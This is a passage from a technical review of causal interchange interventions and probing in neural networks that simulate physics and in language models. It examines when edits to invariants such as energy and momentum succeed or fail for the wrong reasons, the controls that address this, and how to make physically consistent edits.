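Replacing one invariant, total momentum, did change the next-state prediction. For two masses of 1 joined by a spring, the total momentum P = v₁ + v₂ is constant, so it also equals the sum of the two velocities the network predicts for the next step. If a layer stores v₁ and v₂ but the network never adds them, a probe for P still points equally along both. Replacing a momentum of 1 with a donor's value of 2 then raises each stored velocity by 0.5, and the predicted velocities rise too.

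The edit changed the output only because changing the sum of the velocities changes the velocities themselves. Liao and Cao therefore set aside any invariant that is linear in the outputs (a weighted sum of them) as confounded. Their rule is that editing such an invariant changes the prediction for algebraic reasons, while editing one that is nonlinear in the outputs, like energy, leaves the prediction unchanged.

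The paper lists a τ of −1.02 for the momentum of the spring system. A correlation cannot fall below −1, so this number must be something else, perhaps a regression slope. Elsewhere the paper gives −0.69 for the same system. The usable figure in its results table is −0.71, for the total momentum of the wave, though the minus sign is odd. A donor with more momentum should raise the total predicted velocity, so a correct response measured on that total would be positive. The −0.71 shows that the prediction changed, but not that it changed as physics requires.

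Liao and Cao's main evidence for the rule is an experiment that keeps the spring system and its momentum but changes the output. When a network has to output asinh(P), a curved function of momentum, τ becomes +0.60. They attribute the whole change in τ to the algebra. But the new output also depends on momentum alone, so the network now has to produce momentum in some form, which next-state prediction does not require. The cancellation of signs could also explain the original pattern, because the correct response points the same way in every state only for a linear invariant.

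Liao and Cao tested Poseidon-B at two depths, on flow fields they constructed. They edited the kinetic energy and the total horizontal velocity, which is linear in the outputs. Near the output, editing the total velocity changed the prediction (τ = +0.36), but editing the kinetic energy did not (τ = −0.04). In the narrow middle of the network, neither edit had a measurable effect, although a probe decoded the total velocity there with an R² of 0.998.

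A model that predicts the velocity field has to carry the total velocity to its output by some route, yet editing the total velocity in the middle layer changes nothing. The same null result for kinetic energy in that layer therefore can't show that the model ignores kinetic energy. Liao and Cao's explanation is that the many nonlinear layers after the middle break the algebraic link. The information could also bypass the middle layer, because Poseidon-B is a U-Net, a design that usually passes the results of early layers directly to late ones.

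### Does the training objective decide?

The title of Liao and Cao's paper, *The Objective Decides*, refers to the last column of the table above. They argue that the same direction in the same hidden state goes from unused to used once training rewards the invariant. Two experiments are relevant to this claim.

In one version of this experiment, researchers freeze the trained network and fit a small new output head that computes the invariant from its hidden state. The head's predictions have an R² of at least 0.99 and respond strongly when an edit changes the invariant, but that response is almost guaranteed. If the head is a linear function of the hidden state's component along u, replacing that component with a donor's value makes the head output the donor's invariant exactly, so τ must be 1. The result therefore describes the head and doesn't show whether the original network uses the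 invariant to predict the next state. The +0.85 for Poseidon-B comes from a head of this kind.

The other experiment trains a network on the invariant from the start, so the hidden state itself can differ. For the wave, a probe recovered the energy with an R² of 0.13 from a network trained to predict the next state and 0.99 from one trained to output the energy. The energy is a sum of 64 squared terms, and predicting the next state apparently does not require computing it. This supports the claim that the objective shapes what a network represents.

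It also conflicts with the table, where the 0.99 for the wave can't describe the next-state network if that network scored 0.13. In that case, the wave isn't an example of a quantity that is readable but unused, because a linear probe could barely read it. The pendulum and the orbiting particle don't have this conflict.

The size of the effect under the invariant objective is also uncertain. For the pendulum, a more conservative estimate of τ was +0.17 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.28) instead of +0.97, and for angular momentum it was +0.73.

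### When the edit misses what the network uses

A network often holds the same quantity in several places, and an edit along one direction changes only one of them. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a hidden state contains the same number twice, h = (y, y), and a probe happens to read the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). Performance collapses if later layers read the first copy, but it doesn't change if they read the second, and a researcher may then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need y. In both cases, a new probe fitted after the deletion recovers y from the second copy.

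Jiang tested this on small networks that track a running state along a string, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After the probe's direction was deleted, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then kept fitting probes and deleting their directions until new probes did no better than chance or 100 directions were gone, and deleted all those directions inside the running network. On two tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, whereas deleting equally many random directions removed at most 3.9%. In one run, the repeated deletion brought new probes down to chance and the network still solved the task, so a true negative is possible.

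Liao and Cao found signs of the same redundancy. In their networks, later computation undid between 76% and nearly 100% of an interchange's effect within one step. When they widened the pendulum network trained on energy, the probe's R² was 0.97 at 8 units and stayed there. The τ for a single direction rose to +0.70 at 16 units, then fell to +0.19 at 64, presumably because a wider network spreads the energy over more directions. They therefore treat their positive values of τ as lower bounds. The same reasoning applies to the values near zero, although for the pendulum's next-state result they also tested sets of 5 and 16 directions and found no more effect than with random ones.

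Later parts of a network can also take over the function of an edited part. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* lists cases from language models, including attention heads that become active only when the usual ones are removed.

Editing a conserved quantity can also have little effect even when the edit changes every stored copy. If an edit changes every copy of a pendulum's energy but leaves the angle and velocity as they were, later layers can recompute the old energy from them. How to edit energy consistently with the angle and velocity is a separate problem.

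Two technical choices can also produce false negatives. One is standardising activations before fitting a probe, which researchers often do so that each activation has the same spread. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 0.01, and the probe gives both a weight of 1. In the original units the weights are 1 and 100, so the probe's direction points almost entirely along the activation that hardly varies, and an interchange along it barely changes the hidden state. Jiang found a case like this and recommends ignoring single-direction results unless the hidden states vary at least three times as much along the probe's direction as along a random one. Liao and Cao also fitted their probes to standardised activations, so their null results need this check.

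The experimenter must also choose where to edit. Liao and Cao edited the layer where the quantity was most readable, but *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows how that choice can fail in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the parts of the hidden state belonging to the objects contained only weak traces of the total count, yet replacing those parts changed the answer. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same parts with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing them did nothing because the network had already passed the information on. In Jiang's larger networks, too, the layer where the probe did best was never the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

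### Predicting failure on unfamiliar data

Liao and Cao also tested whether their measure predicts anything of practical value, using twelve models trained on a task with a shortcut that worked in training but failed elsewhere. A probe recovered the relevant invariant from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. The "deployment gap" they computed from each model's τ values had a correlation of 0.97 with out-of-distribution accuracy.

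Six of the twelve models relied on the shortcut, with a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14. The other six used the invariant, with a gap of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Two tight clusters produce a correlation close to 1 regardless of the pattern within each cluster, so the correlation of 0.97 amounts to one successful comparison between two kinds of model. It doesn't show that a model with a gap of 0.4 would generalise better than one with a gap of 0.2. The comparison still supports the method, because the edit separated models that the probe could not distinguish.

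In this experiment, a large gap indicates that a model uses the invariant, but Liao and Cao's advice to practitioners treats a large gap as a sign that a model represents a quantity without using it. Anyone reusing the gap should therefore check how it was calculated.

### Running the test and reporting it

A test that avoids these problems takes more work than one interchange, but most of the work is cheap once the probes exist.

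1. Before editing anything, use the simulator to compute how the prediction should change.
2. Give the network the altered state through its normal input, and confirm that it predicts the altered outcome.
3. Fit the probe on data where the quantities vary independently, and find the direction for the edit by regressing the activations on the quantity. Check that the hidden states vary enough along it.
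4. Run interchanges with many donors at every layer, not only the most readable one, and record the whole output.
5. Compare each change with the simulator's, and calculate the correlation, the slope and the average size of the change regardless of sign.
6. Repeat with random directions of the same size and with edits aimed at the wrong object or variable.
7. Run the same procedure on a quantity the network must use, such as angular velocity. If that edit does nothing at some layer, a null result for energy at that layer means nothing either.
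8. If the edit has no effect, refit the probe on the edited hidden states. If the new probe still reads the old value, copies remain, and the edit has to cover more directions. Compare a larger edit with random ones of the same number of directions.

"Unused" is a stronger verdict than "no effect found", and only a null result that survives the last two steps comes close to supporting it. A report on a single quantity can fit in one table:

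| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Network and objective | What the network receives and what training rewarded |
| Quantity | Its formula, and whether it is linear in the outputs |
| Decodability | R² on held-out trajectories, for the network, an untrained copy and the raw inputs |
| Edit | Formula, layers, number of directions, how the direction was fitted and how much the hidden states vary along it |
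| Expected change | The simulator's result, and the network's own prediction from the altered input |
| Measured change | Correlation, slope and average size, with the spread over training runs |
| Controls | Results for random directions, wrong targets and a quantity the network must use |
| Remaining copies | R² of a probe refitted after the edit |
| Range | The states and sizes of edit tested |
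| Verdict | Used, no effect found, or effect explained by algebra |

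## Ruling out edits that succeed or fail for the wrong reason

An interchange can pass the test even if the network makes no use of the edited component. Suppose that, over thousands of pairs, interchanging a pendulum's angular velocity changes the predicted angle exactly as the simulator requires, with a correlation and a slope of 1. The edit may still have created a hidden state that no real pendulum would produce, and the later layers may have reached the right answer by a route that never operates on real inputs.

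### A right answer by an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small example. In pendulum terms, the input is the angular velocity ω, the hidden state is h = (ω, 0, ω), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals ω. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first unit also holds ω but has an output weight of 0, and the second has a weight of 2 but is 0 for every real input.

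Take a pendulum moving right (ω = 1) and a donor moving left (ω = −1), and run an interchange along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The edit leaves h₃ alone, so a plot with h₁ across and h₂ upwards shows everything that changes:

1. The original state is at (1, 0) and the donor at (−1, 0). Every real state lies on the horizontal axis, because h₂ is always 0.
2. The direction u points up and to the right at 45 degrees. The original measures 0.71 along it and the donor −0.71.
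3. The interchange adds the difference, −1.41, times u. This moves the state by 1 to the left and 1 down.
4. The edited state is at (0, −1), directly below the origin and off the line that holds all real states.
5. The second unit now contributes 2·(−1) = −2 to the output, and the untouched third unit still contributes 1. The total is −1, exactly the donor's angular velocity.

The same thing happens for any pair of velocities. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected, because it varies with ω but can't affect the output, and h₂ dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies. An interchange along either one alone doesn't change the output. An interchange along the two combined carries the donor's value into the output by a route that is inactive on real inputs.

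A probe that happens to read ω from h₁ can also lead to a false negative, as in Jiang's example of a duplicated number.

Whether this problem arises depends on how the researcher finds the direction. Regressing the activations on ω gives p = (1, 0, 1), which has no component along h₂ because h₂ never varies. An edit along p turns (1, 0, 1) into (−1, 0, −1), the donor's real hidden state. The problem mainly affects methods that choose a direction by its effect on the output. The best known is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction until interchanges along it produce the outputs the researcher wants.

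### The dispute over edits to single directions

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They used DAS to search one layer for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. The layer's 3,072 units feed a linear map with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the layer can't affect anything later.

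An interchange along the direction they found cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they kept only the part of the direction that the linear map can pass on, the cut was 13.5%. Replacing the layer's entire activation with the donor's increased the preference by 8%. If the layer carried the name order, replacing its entire activation should have cut the preference about as much as replacing one direction. The same three edits on the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output, cut the preference by 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. A cut above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

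Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They pointed out that the suspicious edit changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they see as finding nothing. They also argued that real hidden states normally vary along directions that the next layer can't pass on, so a correct direction will often have a component along them. In the three-unit network, the correct direction is h₃ itself. The part of it that the output weights can pass on is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an edit with that vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so the check would reject the correct direction.

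This last argument depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length one before editing along it, as Makelov and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse, but it restores the full effect, even for the misleading direction u. The network has a single output, so only one direction can influence it, and the usable part of every candidate points along that direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check is sound. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the roles of u and h₃. The GPT-2 result is better evidence, because 768 directions in that layer can affect the output.

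### Hidden states that real inputs never produce

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, tested how often three common editing methods create off-distribution hidden states in language models. The methods were adding the average difference between two classes, replacing hidden states with the output of a sparse autoencoder (a model that rewrites them as sums of a few learned directions), and DAS. With all three, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

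They also proved that overwriting single coordinates must eventually produce such states, unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. For a mass on a spring with energy (x² + v²)/2 and training data with energies up to ½, the states fill a disc of radius 1. Copying v = 1 from a donor into a target with x = 1 and v = 0 gives x = 1, v = 1, which has energy 1, twice the maximum in training.

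Such departures are harmless if the next weight matrix maps them to zero, because later layers then receive the same numbers as before. They can also be harmless if later layers respond only to the sign of a component and the edit changes only its size. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out in the next layer's total can still mislead someone studying the contribution of a single unit.

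In their example of a harmful departure, a layer feeds three units that output zero for negative inputs, and the network answers class A when their total is positive. Real class A states activate only the first or second unit, and real class B states activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B states gives a total of 0.5, so the network answers A. The whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no real state activates. Regressing activations on a quantity therefore avoids the linear trap above but not this one.

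The damage can also appear only under some conditions. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a second input that represents context. When that input was below 0.75, the edited state still gave class A. When it was between 0.75 and 1, the edited state gave a third class, which unedited states give only when the input is above 1. Similarly, an edit of angular velocity that works for one rod length may fail for another.

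As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues trained the alignment to keep each edited state close to the average of real hidden states that have the intended values. On artificial data, this reduced the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without losing accuracy. In tests on new classes, smaller distances were associated with better results. A researcher with a simulator can check an edit more directly by running the altered pendulum through the network as an ordinary input and comparing the resulting hidden state with the edited one.

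### Planting false pathways to test the detectors

Nobody knows which edits of a real network succeed for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases with a known answer by planting pathways of 24 units in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. Each planted unit fires only if its input exceeds the highest value it reaches on any benchmark prompt, so the unedited models behave as before on those prompts. Switching the planted units off after an edit shows whether the edit depended on them. The tasks were choosing between a singular and a plural verb and between "he" and "she". The benchmark covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 edits.

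Three of the four kinds of pathway show up in individual units, which fire or go outside their normal range. The fourth spreads its influence over 128 existing units and keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual. The table gives the probability that each detector ranks a success through a planted pathway above a genuine success, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

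| Detector | Pathway visible in single units | Pathway within normal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the edited state to the nearest real one | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Adding the edit's unnatural part to real states and measuring the change in output | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later units to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later layers towards nearby real states, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

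Distance from real hidden states, measured at the edited layer, was often misleading. On the he-or-she task in every model, false successes were closer to real hidden states than genuine successes were, perhaps because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the model's decision.

The clamping test reruns the later layers with every unit limited to the range it has in real runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scores high in the first column partly because clamping a silent planted unit to zero nearly repeats the step that defines a false success. The second column is more informative, and no detector was reliable there.

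The benchmark also shows that DAS tends to find false pathways. On the he-or-she task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mostly through the planted pathways visible in single units. Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the main directions of natural variation and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. It still succeeded on 12% to 26% of the GPT-2 cases, always through planted pathways. A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of false successes for unrestricted DAS on GPT-2 from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but it didn't fix the restricted version.

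Makelov and colleagues were therefore right that a search for effective directions will find a false route if a convenient one exists. Whether ordinary networks contain many such routes remains open. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended on units outside their normal range. None of restricted DAS's 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B did, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that real information spreads over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes on the verb task did. The check caught 80% to 94% of planted false successes with visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those where every unit stayed in its normal range.

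### Edits just before a linear output layer

An edit to the last hidden layer can succeed by arithmetic alone. If the output is u = W·h + b, adding a vector d to h changes the output by exactly W·d. An edit along any direction that W doesn't map to zero will therefore change the prediction, whatever that direction represents.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, apply sparse autoencoders to physics-informed neural networks. Such a network takes a position x and a time t and outputs the solution of one particular equation, and its training penalises violations of that equation. Patil and colleagues decompose its last hidden layer into 512 learned directions, called atoms, and look for atoms whose activity matches a physical field, such as the track of a moving wave. To test an atom, they subtract its contribution from the hidden state. If zₖ is the atom's activation, dₖ its direction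 and α the strength of the edit, their formula for the change in the output is

Δu(x, t) = α·zₖ(x, t)·(W·dₖ).

The readout weight W·dₖ is the same at every position and time, so the map of the edit's effect is the map of the atom's activation multiplied by a constant. An atom that fires along the wave must change the output along the wave, and doubling α must double the change. The match between the two maps follows from the formula, although Patil and colleagues treat it as mechanistic evidence.

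Their main score, the share of the domain that contains 80% of an edit's effect, has the same problem because the constant cancels out of it. For the heat equation, the share averaged 0.165 for atoms and 0.700 for principal components. The difference shows that activations trained to be mostly zero are zero in more places, but it isn't evidence about how the network computes its solution.

The comparison with matched atoms is more useful, because those atoms had similar average activations but didn't correspond to the physical field. By the paper's definition, a positive difference means the matched atoms had the more concentrated effect. The difference was positive for four of the six equations (up to +0.125) and slightly negative for the other two, yet the paper presents the positive values as successes. The highest correlation between an atom and a physical quantity, 0.951, was for x −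 30t in a network whose solution had an error of about 95%. That quantity is a weighted sum of the network's two inputs, so finding it in the hidden layer isn't surprising.

An edit to an earlier layer can fail the test, because the changed numbers then have to pass through nonlinear units. An edit to the last layer is informative only when compared with an independently known correct change.

### A map flexible enough to fit any algorithm

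The edits so far act along straight directions, but a network may encode a quantity in a curved way. A more general interchange allows for this by passing the hidden state through an invertible map, replacing part of the result with the donor's, and mapping back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map may be any invertible function, almost any network can be matched perfectly to almost any algorithm for the same task.

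The proof makes five assumptions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs always produce different hidden states;
- every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output;
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because every hidden state identifies its input, an arbitrary map can act as a lookup table. It can recover the two inputs the researcher combined, compute the algorithm's answer, and output a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. With such a map, a researcher could "show" both that a pendulum network uses energy to compute its predictions and that the same network never uses energy.

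Sutter and colleagues show that training can find such maps in practice. With flexible maps, they matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the same kind of name task, and the models gave the algorithm's answer after 100% of the edits. The match was also perfect for untrained models of sizes that fail to learn the task even when fully trained. Linear maps matched almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

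Requiring the map to be linear makes the test informative again, because the map can no longer be an arbitrary lookup table. But the test then misses quantities that the network encodes nonlinearly, so the researcher has to justify assuming linearity. Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to choose a more flexible map. In physics, a researcher can often keep the map linear and change the variable instead, as Nanda and colleagues did when they relabelled Othello squares. For example, if a pendulum network stores speed away from the vertical, the researcher would look for that speed and compute the angular velocity from it with a fixed formula.

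A linear map can still be misleading, as the direction u was, so the map should also work on conditions that weren't used to fit it. In the name task, the flexible maps failed when the test sentences used new names. The same fitting procedure should fail on an untrained network. If it succeeds there, the map itself is implementing the algorithm.

### Did the edit change the right thing, and only that?

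Canby and colleagues, who switched BERT's encoding of a subject between singular and plural, also measured side effects. The separate probes that checked their edits, which they call validation probes, read the number of a nearby noun too. The training data for these probes made the two properties vary independently. With total variation distance D, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for completely different ones, the scores for a replacement are

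completeness = 1 − D(reading after the edit, intended value)

selectivity = 1 − D(reading of the other property after, reading before) / (largest possible D).

This selectivity differs from Hewitt and Liang's, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so Canby and colleagues combine completeness (C) and selectivity (S) into a reliability score, 2CS/(C + S). The table gives the results for the last layer of BERT.

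| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear replacement, three methods | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Linear removal, two methods | 0.30–0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43–0.46 |

In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were more reliable than linear replacement, so the best method in one layer may be a poor choice in another. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same three scores to compare editing methods on newer language models.

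For a continuous quantity, completeness can be defined as the fraction of the distance to the donor's value that the reading moves. This check catches the misleading edit in the three-unit example. A validation probe fitted with a penalty on large weights reads ω as (h₁ + h₃)/2. After the edit, h₁ is 0 and h₃ is 1, so the probe reads 0.5. The reading has moved only a quarter of the way from 1 to −1, while the output has moved all the way. Such a mismatch suggests that the edit changed the output by another route. The validation probes can also be wrong, because they were not fitted on edited states.

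### Controls for an edit

Each control excludes a particular explanation, so a convincing result needs several of them.

| Control | Explanation it excludes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edits of equal size along random directions | Any push of this size would change the output this way | A dormant pathway that only a search would find |
| A direction refitted after shuffling the quantity's values between trajectories | The fitting method finds an effective direction for any labels | A second quantity that varies with the first in the data |
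| Wrong-target edits, such as changing another object's velocity | The edit disturbs the prediction in a general way | Interference with a variable that nobody tested |
| Dose-response, with several sizes and both signs | The match at one size was luck | A response that is linear by arithmetic at the last layer |
| Distance from natural hidden states, at the edited layer and later ones | The result comes from an obviously unnatural state | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
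| Unchanged unrelated outputs, checked in varied conditions | The edit damages other parts of the prediction | Damage that appears only in untested conditions |

Carelessly drawn random directions are a weak control for an edit. In the GPT-2 layer, on average only a quarter of a random direction's squared length lies in directions that can affect the output. Differences between pairs of real hidden states, rescaled to the size of the edit, make a fairer comparison.

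A dose-response test is most informative when the correct curve bends. A pendulum that passes the bottom at an angular velocity of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 swings up to 29, 60 or 97 degrees. If a researcher edits the angular velocity once and lets the network continue the rollout, its highest angles should follow that curve. A fixed readout weight can't produce that curve. Large edits can also fail even if the network uses the quantity. A unit that squashes its input into the range from −1 to 1 outputs 0.995 for an input of 3 and 0.999 for an input of 4, so increasing an already large edit barely changes the output. Small edits show whether the network responds before its units reach that limit.

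## Editing quantities that physics ties together

A pendulum's energy depends on its angle and velocity, so a researcher who edits the energy also has to decide whether to change the angle or the velocity.

Take the mass on a spring again, held at x = 1 with v = 0, so that its energy, (x² + v²)/2, is 0.5. Setting the energy to 2 requires x² + v² = 4, which holds for every point on a circle of radius 2. If the position stays at 1, the velocity must become √3 or −√3. If the velocity stays at 0, the position must become 2 or −2. The mass then moves as x(t) = x₀·cos t + v₀·sin t, so these states lead to different futures:

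| State with energy 2 | Position after 0.1 time units | Time until the mass reaches x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, v = √3 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| x = 1, v = −√3 | 0.82 | 5.24 |
| x = 2, v = 0 | 1.99 | 0 |

Without an edit, the position after 0.1 time units would be 0.995. All three edited masses swing out to a distance of 2, so "set the energy to 2" determines how far the mass will swing but not where it will be next.

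Statisticians know this problem from medicine and economics. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and a diet can raise the total through either. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) therefore requires a model of an intervention on the total to specify how the parts change. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) points out that the link between a total and its parts is a definition, so no experiment can break it. It concludes that any causal claim about a total assumes a rule for how the parts change, even if the rule is unstated. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) questions whether a total always has a definite effect. In its example, one part influences the outcome and the other does not, so the same change in the total may or may not affect the outcome.

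### What a contradictory edit can test

If an edit changes only the energy direction of a hidden state, the state may then encode x = 1, v = 0 and E = 2. These values are physically inconsistent, so the simulator cannot provide a correct output for comparison. The edit can still be informative, because different hypotheses about the network predict different outputs.

| Hypothesis about the network | Predicted position after 0.1 time units |
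|---|---|
| It computes the motion from x and v and never reads the stored energy | 0.995 |
| It recomputes the energy from x and v in a later layer and uses the new value | 0.995 |
| It uses x and the stored energy to work out the speed | 1.17 or 0.82 |
| It uses v and the stored energy to work out the distance from the centre | 1.99 |
| It averages the stored position with the one that v and the energy imply | 1.49 |

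The speed hypothesis gives two values because a mass at its turning point has no direction of motion. Starting from a moving mass avoids this. At x = 1 and v = 1 the energy is 1, and raising it to 2.5 implies a velocity of 2 in the direction the mass is already moving.

Liao and Cao overwrote energy alone and found that the next-state predictions did not change. This result fits the top two rows equally well, but a probe for energy, refitted in the later layers, can distinguish them. The probe would still read 2 if the network ignores the stored energy, and would read 0.5 if the network has recomputed it. An in-between output such as 1.49 is harder to interpret, because a network can also produce odd values when the edited hidden state is off-distribution.

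### Four ways to make a consistent edit

To compare a network's prediction with the simulator's after editing the energy, the researcher has to choose one real state with the new energy and decide when each of the other quantities may change.

| Edit, starting from x = 1, v = 0 | Must change at once | Must stay fixed | May change only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the stored velocity to √3 and let later layers update the energy | v, then E within the same step | x | x |
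| Follow the slope of the energy to x = 2 | x and E | v | v |
| Write v = √3 and E = 2 together | v and E | x | x |
| Swap in the whole hidden state of a real run at x = 1, v = √3 | Everything that differs between the two runs | Whatever the runs share | The rest of the donor's future |

**Editing the state variables** is the simplest choice, and it works if the layer stores only x and v. But suppose the layer also stores the energy, so that h = (x, v, E). Regressing these activations on v gives the direction (0, 1, 0), because leftward and rightward velocities are equally common in the data, so E is uncorrelated with v. Editing along this direction sets the velocity to √3 but leaves the stored energy at its old value of 0.5, so the hidden state is contradictory again.

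Editing several quantities jointly keeps them consistent with one another. The researcher regresses each activation on x, v, x², xv and v², uses the fit to predict the hidden state before and after the change, and adds the difference to the actual hidden state. For this layer the difference is (0, √3, 1.5), so the edit changes velocity and energy together.

A straight path between two consistent states can also pass through inconsistent values. The states (x, v) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have energy 2, but their midpoint, (1, 1), has energy 1. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same effect in a language model that predicts numbers spread around a mean in a bell curve. Moving its hidden state in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 also widened the bell curve, and at 500 the predictions were far too spread out. When the edit followed the curved path that the hidden states naturally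 take, the mean moved and the spread stayed about the same. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that curved paths also gave outputs closer to the model's normal ones than straight paths did on questions about days of the week.

**Following the gradient** changes the energy with the smallest change to the state. The gradient is the rate at which energy rises with each variable, which for the spring is (x, v). At x = 1, v = 0 it points along x, so the edit stretches the spring and leaves the velocity at 0. A single step sized from the starting slope would overshoot to x = 2.5, with an energy of 3.125, so the edit must be made in small steps.

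The smallest change depends on the units, however. At x = 1, v = 1, the gradient is (1, 1), and the edit raises position and velocity equally. If a network stores the velocity multiplied by ten, the gradient with respect to its stored numbers is (1, 0.1), and the edit raises the position 100 times as much as the velocity. The position and velocity that a gradient edit in a hidden state produces therefore depend on the network's scaling, even when the edit reaches the requested energy, and the researcher has to decode x and v afterwards to find them.

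Swapping whole states avoids contradictions because the donor state comes from a real input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes interchanges as limited to values that occur on actual inputs. If a researcher replaces everything, the network continues the donor's run, so the result doesn't show which quantity produced the new prediction. Whole swaps are more useful as a check that the editing code works and as an upper limit for smaller edits.

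### One velocity edit, twelve steps

Liu and Chen edited state variables and left the derived ones to follow. A single four-direction edit redirected a 12-step rollout of two colliding discs. For scoring, they sorted quantities as in the table above. At the moment of the edit, one velocity component of one disc must change, while both discs' positions and the other three velocity components must stay the same. Quantities computed from these, such as the discs' relative velocity and kinetic energy, must change at once. Later positions, collision times and velocities after a collision may change only through the discs' motion.

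A case counts as a success only if it passes five checks. Four measure the error in the edited velocity, in 13 derived quantities, in the whole predicted future and in the coordinates that should not have changed. The fifth tests whether the predicted motion obeys the simulator's rules. Liu and Chen scored cases with no collision separately from cases in which the discs would have collided without the edit, and required 80% success in each group.

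They chose four directions because no smaller number they tried passed both groups in at least two of three networks. They then froze the procedure and applied the same two-out-of-three rule to the new networks.

| New network | Success without collisions | Success with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

None of these controls reproduced the effect: leaving the hidden state alone, making a random edit of the same size, editing the wrong disc, and editing at the wrong time. Four directions fitted at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 without refitting.

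The success rates look less impressive given how small the edits were. Liu and Chen changed velocities by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264. In cases without collisions, the edited velocity could miss its target by 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the disc and the axis, and still pass. A network that predicted perfectly and received no edit would therefore have passed all five checks for the two smaller changes. If the three sizes were about equally common, making no edit would score roughly 67%, so the third network's 71.1% is hardly a success. The better networks clearly beat that baseline, and the comparison with random edits supports the result, but a breakdown by edit size would make the evidence much stronger.

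Each edit was a weighted sum of the discs' true state and the requested change. When the velocity v of a disc of mass 1 changes by δ, its kinetic energy changes by vδ + δ²/2, and no weighted sum of v and δ can produce the product vδ. So if the hidden state held its own copy of the kinetic energy, these edits would have left it wrong. The rollouts succeeded anyway, which suggests that the network does not depend on such a copy or soon corrects it, although the loose limits could hide a small error.

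**Joint edits.** Liu and Chen edited both velocity components of one disc together, reusing the directions and weights they had fitted on single changes. The success rate was 90%, compared with 97% when the network received the altered state as an ordinary observation. In networks that had also seen joint changes during training, the figures were 98% and 99%. Edits that changed the velocity by the right amount but in the wrong direction did worse.

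Because the edit is a weighted sum, a joint edit is essentially the two single edits added together, but the network's own response to a joint change was not the sum of its responses to the single changes. Liu and Chen scored this mismatch from 0 (identical) to 2 (opposite), and it was 0.62 in the networks trained on single changes and 0.50 in those trained on both. An edit can therefore lead to the right future without recreating the hidden state that a real change would have caused. The score rescales every direction by its natural variation, so part of the mismatch may lie in directions that have little influence.

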